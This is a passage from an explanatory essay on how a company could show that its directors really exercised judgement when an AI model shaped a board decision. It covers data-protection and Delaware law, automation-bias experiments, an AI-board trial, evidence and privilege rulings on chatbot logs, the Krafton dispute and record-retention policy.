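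### A human who only adds a signature

Data-protection law tests more directly whether human approval is meaningful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that affect them significantly and rest solely on automated processing. A company could avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposed. European regulators' guidance therefore requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

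The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal did not accept it, because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained their qualifications or knowledge.

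These rulings are an analogy for boards. Article 22 protects the person about whom a company makes a decision, and buying a supplier is not a decision about a person in that sense. Article 22 could apply directly if a board approved a list of dismissals that software had drawn up. The burden of proof also differs, since Uber had to show that its employees' involvement mattered, while a Delaware shareholder has to show that the directors did not inform themselves.

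A verifier can still use the court's approach of examining the facts behind a statement that a human was involved. D has the authority to reject the purchase and, as a director, presumably the competence. The remaining questions are whether D had the valuation as well as the summary, whether D had time to read the valuation, and whether anyone on the board has ever rejected the assistant's recommendation. The company can answer the first question from R and the record of delivery to D, but it would have to keep other records to answer the other two.

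### Does deference depend on human judgement?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that the business judgment rule assumes that directors' decisions, even bad ones, are mainly their own. Courts defer out of respect for the directors' judgement. If directors pass on the output of a system that they neither understand nor question, that reason for deference disappears, and the rule protects abdication instead of discretion. They argue that courts can justify deference only where AI assists human judgement without replacing it, but they do not propose new duties or a weaker rule.

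The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards, but it requires documentation, traceability and human oversight from companies that build and use certain AI systems. Montagnani and Passador expect these requirements to shape what courts look for from directors, but they also fear that paperwork may replace thought. They call such paperwork "rituals of verification", a phrase from the sociologist Michael Power. Valid signatures and attestation reports could easily become such a ritual, and a more convincing one than a paper file, because software does check the signatures and reports.

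Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, a post on Oxford's law faculty blog, explains how this can happen without bad faith. A company approves a tool for one purpose, and people gradually use it for another while the approval stays on file. Suppose the board approves the assistant in January to summarise papers. By June, three directors read only the last line of each summary, which is a recommendation on whether to approve. The model, system prompt and code have not changed, so every attestation report matches its reference values, but the assistant now makes a decision the directors used to make. Erpenbach recommends that boards regularly check which decisions a system is shaping and who relies on it. Somebody would have to ask the directors how they use the assistant, because no digest records that.

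One objection is that courts' deference to boards never depended on the quality of anyone's thinking. Bainbridge (2004), in *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine*, defends the rule mainly as a limit on courts, which are badly placed to review business decisions and could discourage sensible risks by trying. On this view, judges are no better placed to review a board's decision when the board used AI. But the rule still requires the board to have made a decision. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the rule does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions or, without a conscious decision, failed to act. *Bekier* reaches a similar conclusion under a different statute. The law therefore requires some human judgement, though possibly very little.

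Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, another post on the Oxford blog, challenges the preference for human judgement, arguing that directors owe their seats to people they are supposed to supervise and move in the same circles. For example, Jack Dorsey's company Block bought the music service Tidal for $300 million, and Dorsey was a friend of Tidal's owner, Jay-Z. A court called the deal a terrible business decision but dismissed a shareholder's claim. Resnick takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li to seat AI systems as voting independent directors, on the ground that software has no friends or career to protect and that people can audit, test and improve it.

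The point about testing is serious. If judgement means that a good reason would have changed the vote, a verifier can test an AI for it fairly directly by running the same configuration on 500 versions of the board pack with the price or the lawsuit altered, but nobody can run that test on D. Human directors also have an obvious interest in a rule that reserves their jobs for humans.

The proposal has a gap where this board is vulnerable. An AI director has no friendships to bias it, but B's staff could write its system prompt, which would make it less independent than E. Resnick replies to a similar point about designers' bias that AI directors should be compared with existing boards, not with perfection. That is fair, and the question then becomes who controls the configuration. An AI also cannot pay damages or lose its reputation, and Resnick accepts that it is currently outside the liability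 system. Kourabas and Tsang (2025), in *The Board Monitoring Function*, conclude that individual directors stay responsible for the board's decisions even if AI helps them overcome their lack of time and information. They want rules on which humans oversee a decision and how those humans should decide.

Resnick's argument is a reason to change the law on who may be a director, but it does not justify a company claiming that its human directors made a decision they did not make.

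### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers can test people's judgement by planting errors in advice and counting how many people notice, which a verifier can't do. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

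In the first experiment, a correct assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Participants who consulted the faulty assistant followed its wrong answer about 80% of the time. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but faulty advice still did harm. A director's sincere statement that they felt sure about the purchase is therefore weak evidence that they examined it.

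Results from low-stakes puzzles may not apply to professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice. The sample is small, but the doctors were working in their own field and knew that such systems make mistakes.

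An older experiment comes closest to board work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case and asked which of a company's brands it should invest in. The answer required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews, and the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training session on using it. Graders nevertheless rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, including the wrong ones. Current models would probably solve that case, but the graders' preference should still worry a verifier, because a well-argued note in the minutes may come from a director who misunderstood the issue.

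The way a system presents its advice can affect how much people rely on it when it is wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with a language model's answers. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A summary that links each figure to a page of the valuation should therefore be safer than one that explains at length why the price is fair.

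Making people think first can also reduce their reliance on wrong AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people with a simulated AI that suggested changes to meals. In some versions, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice or ask for it. These versions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants most disliked the versions that worked best.

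None of these results gives the probability that D would miss an error in the summary, because the tasks had correct answers and the participants worked alone. A board may do better because C can point out the mistake to the others, or worse because each director assumes that another has read the annexes.

### An AI board outscores six human ones

In another experiment, described in *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. Each board held a meeting, scheduled for two hours for the humans, and the researchers kept transcripts. Human experts and AI systems then assessed the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, depth of discussion and the chair's performance. The human boards also assessed themselves.

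The AI board did better than the human boards on almost every criterion. Assessors found that it reached clear resolutions with contingencies and next steps, quoted figures from the documents and reconciled discrepancies between them. The human boards went over their options repeatedly and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read", the papers sent out in advance. The AI board was weak on the informal and personal side of governance.

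These results partly support Resnick's case. But there was only one AI board, so nobody knows how much results would vary between AI boards, and the business case had no later outcome against which to check the assessors' judgements. Transcripts favour participants who speak in complete, well-organised sentences, and an AI assessor may prefer text that resembles its own. A real board also has to persuade a reluctant chief executive, and the chatbots did that kind of work badly.

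If the shareholder's expert were given all seven transcripts without labels and asked which board had thought hardest about its papers, the expert would probably choose the board with no humans. This is a problem for a verifier who relies on transcripts as evidence of human judgement.

### Reading time

A board portal can log how long each director had each document open. Two hours on the valuation suggests that a director read it, but opening the file and leaving the room produces the same log. A director who prints the valuation and reads it for three hours may have a log of only thirty seconds. Once directors know that these times are checked, careless directors have a reason to leave files open, and careful ones may avoid reading on paper.

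The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 70% chance that a director reads carefully. Before anyone knows about the log, 90% of careful readers and 30% of careless ones have the valuation open for over an hour:

```
before:  0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875
after:   0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.724
```

At first, a log showing that a director had the file open for an hour raises the verifier's confidence from 70% to about 88%. If careless directors learn to leave the file open and 80% of them reach an hour, the same log raises it only to 72%. The company would then be collecting intrusive data about its directors that adds almost no evidence.

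Timing records can disprove careful reading more easily than they can prove it. At two minutes a page, a 300-page pack takes ten hours to read. If the portal first released the pack at 9:52 and all five directors had voted by 10:15, none of them read it properly, even if the minutes record otherwise. A timestamp token on R can't establish this, because the directors could have had the pack earlier. The verifier would also need the portal's release log and the directors' emails. Those records could have exposed the late papers in *Bekier* quite easily.

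### Questions and changes

Questions are harder to produce by accident. If C asks why the allowance for the lawsuit is $300,000 in the summary but $3 million on page 12 of the valuation, then C, or a person or AI helping C, has almost certainly compared the two. Sharry and colleagues list preparing questions among the legitimate uses of AI, and AICD describes a director who asked a model what the investor Warren Buffett and the strategy scholar Michael Porter would want to know about a takeover. He said that its questions improved the discussion. There is nothing wrong with this use of AI, but it means that a good opening question no longer shows that the director understood the issue. A follow-up to an unexpected answer from B is better evidence, because the director has less chance to prepare it.

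Minutes usually leave out follow-up questions. The secretary could record the few exchanges that affected the decision, such as "C asked whether the seller would cover losses above $3 million; B said no; the board discussed a lower price." Recording every question by name would encourage each director to ask one just to appear in the minutes, and B could give them friendly questions in advance.

Changes to the resolution have a similar weakness. A director who makes B's authority depend on settling the lawsuit has either thought about the lawsuit or accepted a suggestion from someone who had. If the company treated edits as proof of diligence, A, who read everything and changed nothing, would look careless. Directors would start altering good drafts, and lawyers would have to repair them.

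### Dissent

E's vote against the purchase shows that E did not simply follow the recommendation. It is little evidence about A and D, who voted the same way for very different reasons. E could also have opposed the deal without exercising judgement, for instance because a private chatbot advised against it or because E opposes everything B proposes.

A verifier can learn more from a long run of votes than from a single one. Suppose the assistant has recommended approval of 200 proposals, an outside review finds that 12 of them had serious faults visible in the papers, and the board approved all 12 without comment. That would be strong evidence that the directors were following the assistant, although each approval looks fine by itself. If the board had rejected or amended nine of the 12, the company could reasonably claim that its directors were exercising judgement. Counting how often the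 board disagrees with the assistant, without reviewing who was right, would be much less informative. The board might agree with a good assistant 200 times because all 200 recommendations were right, and a chair could raise the number of disagreements by arranging for the board to reject a few trivial proposals.

People outside B's staff have to do the review, and it takes years to build up enough decisions. The review also judges the board as a group, so it would not show that C caught all nine faults while D slept.

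### Reasons written before the AI's view

Of the possible signs, a short note written before a director sees the assistant's summary seems the most useful. It adapts the idea that Buçinca and colleagues tested, and a company can enforce the order with tools it already has:

1. The portal releases the agreement and the valuation but holds back the AI-written summary.
2. Each director writes a few sentences on the main reason for the purchase, the main risk and how they are inclined to vote.
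3. The software adds a salt, hashes the note and obtains a timestamp token for the digest.
4. The portal releases the summary, and the director can add a second note on anything that changed their mind.

The digest lets a director prove later what they thought before reading the summary, without showing the note to B or the other directors now. If A writes that the $3 million allowance looks low and then reads $300,000 in the summary, A is likely to notice the conflict. If A changes from "against" to "for" and explains why, the two notes come closer than anything else in the bundle to showing that A changed position for a reason.

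D can defeat the scheme by having a private chatbot write the note. Five notes that raise the same points in the same order would look suspicious, but directors who read the same valuation should agree on much of it anyway. The procedure could also do harm, because people who commit themselves in writing may defend their first view more stubbornly, and a director who fears a lawsuit may write something too bland to be useful. It takes perhaps half an hour of each director's time on top of the reading, which is reasonable for a $40 million purchase but far too long for approving last month's minutes.

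A company could instead test its directors away from real decisions. Once a year, an outside adviser could give each director an invented board pack with an AI-written summary that omits a serious problem in the annexes, and see who finds it. Researchers have run the same experiment on doctors and consultants. Directors should know that the exercise is taking place, because planting errors in real papers would destroy their trust in the secretary. They will then read more carefully than usual, so passing shows that a director can catch such an error, not that they did so on the day of the vote. Failing is more informative, because if a director misses the problem even when expecting one, a verifier has good reason to doubt that they would have noticed it in ordinary board papers.

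## Legal weight, disclosure and adoption of the records

If the shareholder sues over the $40 million purchase, the note that A wrote before seeing the AI summary may be A's best evidence, and D's note may be the shareholder's. The company can't choose to produce only A's. A court first decides whether it may consider a record (admissibility) and then how much the record proves (weight). Cryptography makes records a little easier to admit, but disputes about boards are mostly about weight.

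### Getting a digest into evidence

In a US federal court, a party that offers a document needs enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the document is what the party claims. This standard is low, and ordinary emails routinely meet it. Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party use a written certificate instead of a witness for this purpose.

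Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the portal's log of D's approval, and a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the qualified person certifies that a "process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. The committee that drafted the rule had hashes in mind. The company's IT manager could hash the purchase agreement in the archive, hash the copy for the court and certify that the hashes match. The company must give the shareholder written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

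That match connects the copy to the archive but doesn't show that the board approved the agreement. To show that, the company also needs the resolution containing R, the directors' signatures and somebody to explain how the portal produced them. Even then, the other side can dispute the contents. The committee's notes give the example of a certified spreadsheet, which an opponent can still call unreliable because the certificate shows only that the spreadsheet came from the computer. Vermont courts similarly presume, under a statute on blockchain records, that a properly verified record is authentic and correctly dated, but not that its contents are true.

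Authentic minutes also have to satisfy the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. The rule doesn't stop the shareholder from using the minutes against the company, because they are the company's own statement. But if the company offers them to prove that the directors discussed the lawsuit for twenty minutes, it will normally need the exception for business records. Somebody with knowledge of the meeting must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the meeting, and keeping such records must be the company's regular practice. The judge can still exclude the record if the circumstances suggest that it is untrustworthy. An AI draft fits the exception fairly well if a secretary who attended the meeting corrected it, but badly if nobody checked it, even if the software hashed it promptly.

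### A genuine resolution with a doubtful reason

The Krafton dispute shows that proving a board record authentic may settle little. Krafton, a video game publisher, followed ChatGPT's plan for escaping a payment to a studio it had bought. On 1 July 2025, Krafton dismissed the studio's three leaders and filled the studio's board with its own representatives. The same day, the new board resolved that the studio could not release its next game, *Subnautica 2*, without a further vote. In the resolution, the board stated that it had reviewed the game and found it unready.

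Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, accepted that the board had the authority to adopt this resolution. But she thought the trial evidence cast doubt on the stated reason and suggested it was a pretext, partly because Krafton's own publishing team had supported the release. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and declared the resolution ineffective as far as it interfered with his contractual control over the launch. Signatures from all the directors and a timestamp would have been stronger evidence of the vote, but they would not have made the stated reason more credible.

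The parties submitted 1,538 joint exhibits to the court, including internal messages and meeting notes. Better proof that each one was genuine would probably have changed little, because the parties mostly disputed what Krafton's executives had intended.

### Electronic consents in Delaware and qualified signatures in Europe

Under section 141(f) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a board can act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or by electronic transmission, unless the company's charter or bylaws restrict this. Section 116, added in 2019, defines an electronic signature as a symbol or process that a person attaches to a document with the intent to sign or adopt it. An email from each director with the words "I consent to the attached resolution" can therefore be enough. A passkey adds evidence of who sent the consent, but the law doesn't require one. If a director's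 AI agent submitted the consent while the director was asleep, the cryptographic signature would still verify, but the director would have a respectable argument that they never signed, because the definition requires intent.

Section 224 lets a company keep its minute books and other records in "distributed electronic networks or databases". Delaware added that phrase in 2017, mainly so that companies could keep share registers on blockchains. The company must be able to turn the records into clearly legible paper form within a reasonable time, and an accurate printout is admissible as evidence to the same extent as an original paper record. A company that put only h4 on a blockchain would also have to keep the resolution itself, because h4's 64 characters would be legible in print but nobody could read the resolution from them.

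The EU's eIDAS regulation gives more weight to signatures made with particular technologies. A court may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" signature automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten one. To make one, a director needs a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the director's identity, and a certified device or service that protects the signing key. An ordinary passkey has no such certificate, so D's fingerprint approval would count as a lower grade of signature, and the company might have to prove that D made it.

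Courts presume that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that the data has not changed since. Anyone who disputes the date has to disprove it, which is an advantage over a token from an ordinary service. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. A European board that wants these presumptions should buy qualified services from the start, because a qualified timestamp obtained in 2028 cannot prove that a record existed in 2026.

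### Why lawyers prefer thin records

Many company lawyers would advise the board to keep much less than the earlier proposals require. Minutes are meant to summarise a meeting, and secretaries often destroy their notes and drafts once the board has approved the final text. They can have an innocent reason for doing so. If the secretary's draft wrongly reports that C opposed the purchase, the shareholder's lawyer can quote it beside the corrected version to suggest a cover-up.

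In US civil litigation, each side can demand relevant documents that the other possesses or controls, unless a legal protection applies. AI prompts, outputs and logs generally fall under the same rules as other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). The law firm adds that a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it, even if it is on someone else's server. The shareholder could demand a full lineage graph on the same terms.

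Reviewing these records also costs money, even though hashing them costs almost nothing. If the assistant and portal create 300 extra records for each of ten meetings a year, the company has 9,000 after three years. A lawyer who checks 50 an hour for relevance and privilege would need 180 hours to review them.

Two US rulings from early 2026 have made lawyers more nervous about chatbot logs. In the New York case, an executive named Bradley Heppner pleaded not guilty to charges including securities fraud and falsifying corporate records. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

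In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the question of purpose closer, because Heppner said he had meant to talk to his lawyers. But the lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent. Because they had not, the exchanges also were not work product, a protection for material prepared for litigation.

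A footnote in the ruling should worry boards more than the main holding. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he had given up the privilege in it. Suppose D pastes the lawyers' report on the supplier's lawsuit into a consumer chatbot. The other side in that lawsuit could argue that the report is no longer privileged. The company would answer that the privilege belongs to the company and that D had no authority to give it away, a point the court didn't have to consider in *Heppner*.

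Some commentary made the ruling sound broader than it was. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that Rakoff applied traditional rules and did not hold that using AI automatically forfeits privilege. Several other courts have been more protective:

- In federal civil cases, work product includes material that a party prepares without a lawyer, as Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* explains.
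- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court refused to make a plaintiff who represented herself hand over her AI materials. It reasoned that chatbots "are tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent (Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*).
- In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in March 2026, a Colorado federal court held that storing work product with an outside AI provider does not by itself waive protection. Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists it among the rulings.
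- A Texas court mostly protected a party's ChatGPT exchanges in June 2026 but imposed some duties of disclosure, according to Duane Morris' *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026). The firm represented a party in that case.

The National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* describes a September 2026 ruling by a Nevada federal court on how much of a ChatGPT log an expert witness had to disclose. The expert had used ChatGPT to research and draft his report, and a magistrate judge had ordered him to produce all 40 pages of the log. The district judge overturned that order. The expert had to hand over the AI's summaries of past cases, which he had considered in forming his opinion, but not his prompts, his preparation for questioning or his drafts.

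These rulings would do little to protect D's Sunday-night conversation about the valuation, because they cover preparation for a lawsuit. D was preparing for a vote, with no lawsuit expected and no lawyer involved.

### Krafton's deleted chats

In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast in its base case that the company would have to pay $191.8 million of the possible $250 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, feared looking like a "pushover", and in early June he asked ChatGPT for help.

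Kim deleted that conversation, and he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant logs. But a message survived in which he complained to his colleague Maria Park that ChatGPT was starting to answer "that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out". He had also shared ChatGPT's "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario" with Richard Yoon, the company's head of strategy. The document, which Will quotes at length, advised Krafton to lock down the rights to publish the game and prepare materials for its legal defence.

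Messages between people contributed at least as much to Krafton's defeat as the chatbot conversations did. Yoon wrote to Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton also lost on the contract itself, because none of its reasons for the dismissals met the agreed definition of cause. The title of Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (2026) therefore probably overstates the chatbot's role.

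The March 2026 ruling left open whether Krafton owed any of the $250 million. The parties settled at the end of June and agreed to withdraw all their lawsuits (The Korea Times, *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses*, 2026), so the court will not decide it.

Kim tried to leave no trail of some of his chats, but he had to explain the gap under oath, and the most embarrassing parts remained in other people's files. The case therefore gives executives little reason to think that leaving no trail is better.

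### When a thin record hurts the directors

Sparse records can also hurt directors in court. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a fatal listeria outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. If the directors had discussed it, fuller minutes might have helped them.

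Late minutes cause similar trouble. In *Netsmart* (2007), the company finalised the minutes of several important meetings in one batch, after shareholders had sued over its sale. The Delaware Court of Chancery called this "not confidence-inspiring". The company could have answered that criticism with a timestamp token from the week of each meeting, provided that the secretary had written the minutes by then.

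A fuller record would help A most, because ordinary minutes don't distinguish A's careful reading from D's quick click. It would also help E, who might otherwise have to rely on the secretary to record the dissent accurately. Directors who didn't do the work have the best reason to oppose detailed records, although careful directors may dislike such records too.

Delaware's 2025 changes to shareholder inspection have weakened one argument for keeping thin records. Section 220 lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, inspect certain company records before suing. Shareholders' lawyers had increasingly asked for emails and text messages as well as formal papers. The amended section lists what counts as "books and records", including board minutes, records of any board action, and materials the board received in connection with its actions.

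For the purchase, the list would cover the minutes, the resolution and the eight documents under R, including the AI-written summary. The directors' signed approvals are arguably records of the board's action. D's private chat seems to fall outside the list, as do lineage records, attestation reports and drafts unless somebody gave them to the board. To see other specific records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential to the purpose.

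If the company has no minutes, however, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which could well mean emails. So a company benefits from keeping proper formal records, and keeping additional ones no longer widens an inspection much. But if the shareholder sues and the case survives a motion to dismiss, ordinary discovery can still reach the drafts and logs.

### Keeping the digest and deleting the file

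One compromise is to keep the digest of every draft but delete the drafts. Suppose the secretary's log lists seven drafts of the minutes, each with a salted digest, a timestamp and an author. After the board approves the final version, the company deletes the other six files.

The log still proves that six other files existed by certain times, but not what they contained. If the shareholder claims that draft 3 had a paragraph about C's warning, neither the shareholder nor the company can use the digest alone to prove whether it did. But if E kept a copy, anyone with the salt can hash it, and a match establishes that it is identical to draft 3, even though the company deleted its own copy.

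An opponent can use the log to question the secretary even without copies of the drafts themselves. Six deleted drafts may be unremarkable, but the shareholder's lawyer will ask why the secretary made four of them on the evening after E complained about the minutes. The secretary must answer from memory, because the drafts that might have shown four corrections to the spelling of the supplier's name are gone.

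Deleting the salt along with the file prevents most of this, because nobody can match E's copy to the digest in the log without the salt. But a dishonest secretary could keep the salts for helpful drafts and delete the others, so the company needs a fixed rule that covers every salt and someone outside B's staff to apply it.

In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend deletion (a "litigation hold"). The law firm Katten advises naming AI tools, including consumer ones, in the notice to employees. A retention policy is not improper in itself, and the US Supreme Court accepted in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that companies commonly have such policies partly to keep information from others. Deleting records becomes dangerous once E has emailed the board to say that the shareholders will sue.

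Under Federal Rule 37(e), a court can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. The court may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable or decide the case against that party. Delaware's Court of Chancery can also impose these serious penalties for recklessness. Keeping digests is no defence to breaching a litigation hold, because a digest does not replace a lost draft. However, a digest could reduce the harm from the loss by confirming that a copy from a director's laptop matches the lost draft.

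Deleting a chat may not destroy it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. The court ended that duty for new conversations that autumn, but D could not have known on a given Sunday whether the provider was under such an order.

By contrast, privacy law can require a company to delete records. Under the EU's GDPR, a company may not keep personal data for longer than it needs, and people can in some cases demand erasure. A draft that discusses the supplier's finance director by name contains personal data. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so a well-founded legal hold will usually override a request to erase the draft, but only for material that the claim requires.

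The digest may be personal data too. In draft guidelines on blockchains from 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, warned that hashing personal data does not necessarily make it anonymous. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data stripped of names is personal can depend on whether the holder can link it to a person. On that reasoning, a salted digest in a public log probably stops being personal data once nobody has the file or the salt, though I know of no ruling on a board's records. In any case, a company should put only salted digests in a log it can't edit.

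The law often fixes how long a company must keep final minutes. UK companies must keep the minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years. A sensible policy for drafts would depend on the decision. The company could delete drafts about last month's minutes as soon as the board approves the final text, but keep everything about the $40 million purchase for at least three years. That is the usual period for bringing a claim for breach of directors' duties in Delaware, and courts can extend it if somebody concealed the breach.

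### Adoption as of December 2026

The general-purpose tools have reached very different stages of standardisation, and the specifications written for AI records have barely started:

| Specification | Use for a board | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 | Timestamp tokens | Proposed standard since 2001 |
| PROV-DM | Describing a document's history | W3C recommendation since 2013 |
| RFC 8785 | Canonical JSON | Informational, published outside the IETF's standards process |
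| Certificate Transparency 2.0 | Public append-only logs | Experimental |
| RFC 9334 | Terms and models for attestation | Informational |
| Yamakawa's provenance framework | Logging AI output and its review | Individual Internet-Draft |
| Reilly's register of AI systems | Claims of completeness | Individual Internet-Draft |

Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft to the IETF, the body that develops most internet standards. The draft expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed the text or that any working group intends to. A supplier that claims to "comply with an IETF standard" because it follows either draft would be misleading its customers.

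Suppliers of board software such as Diligent and OnBoard advertise encryption, access controls, voting and electronic signatures. These features help a company manage its records, but an outsider checking the records usually has to trust the supplier's log. No major supplier appears to document a way to export a resolution with the root of its board pack, the directors' signatures over both, and an attestation of the AI assistant, in a form an outsider could verify without the supplier's help.

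Parts of the bundle are already in common use. Electronic signature services such as DocuSign seal the finished PDF with a digital signature and issue a certificate listing when each person signed. In Estonia, people can use their national identity card to put a qualified signature on a board resolution, and anyone with the file can check it using free software. These signatures cover the text and, in Estonia's case, give strong evidence of who signed, but they don't record the earlier drafts or the AI's involvement.

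No company or AI developer appears to have published a board decision that outsiders could verify from drafts to approvals, with evidence of which AI assistant ran. Boards rarely publish their resolutions, so some may keep such records privately. But the supporting services were also missing in 2026. None of the largest AI providers attested the models behind their ordinary services, and Figuera reported no adoption of his signed receipts.

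The people who receive board decisions have given companies little reason to adopt cryptographic records. The supplier's owner will accept the secretary's certificate, as buyers and sellers have for decades, and so will the bank lending the $40 million. A bank could change that by asking for the signed resolution and the root of the board pack before it releases the money. Providing them would take the secretary perhaps an hour.
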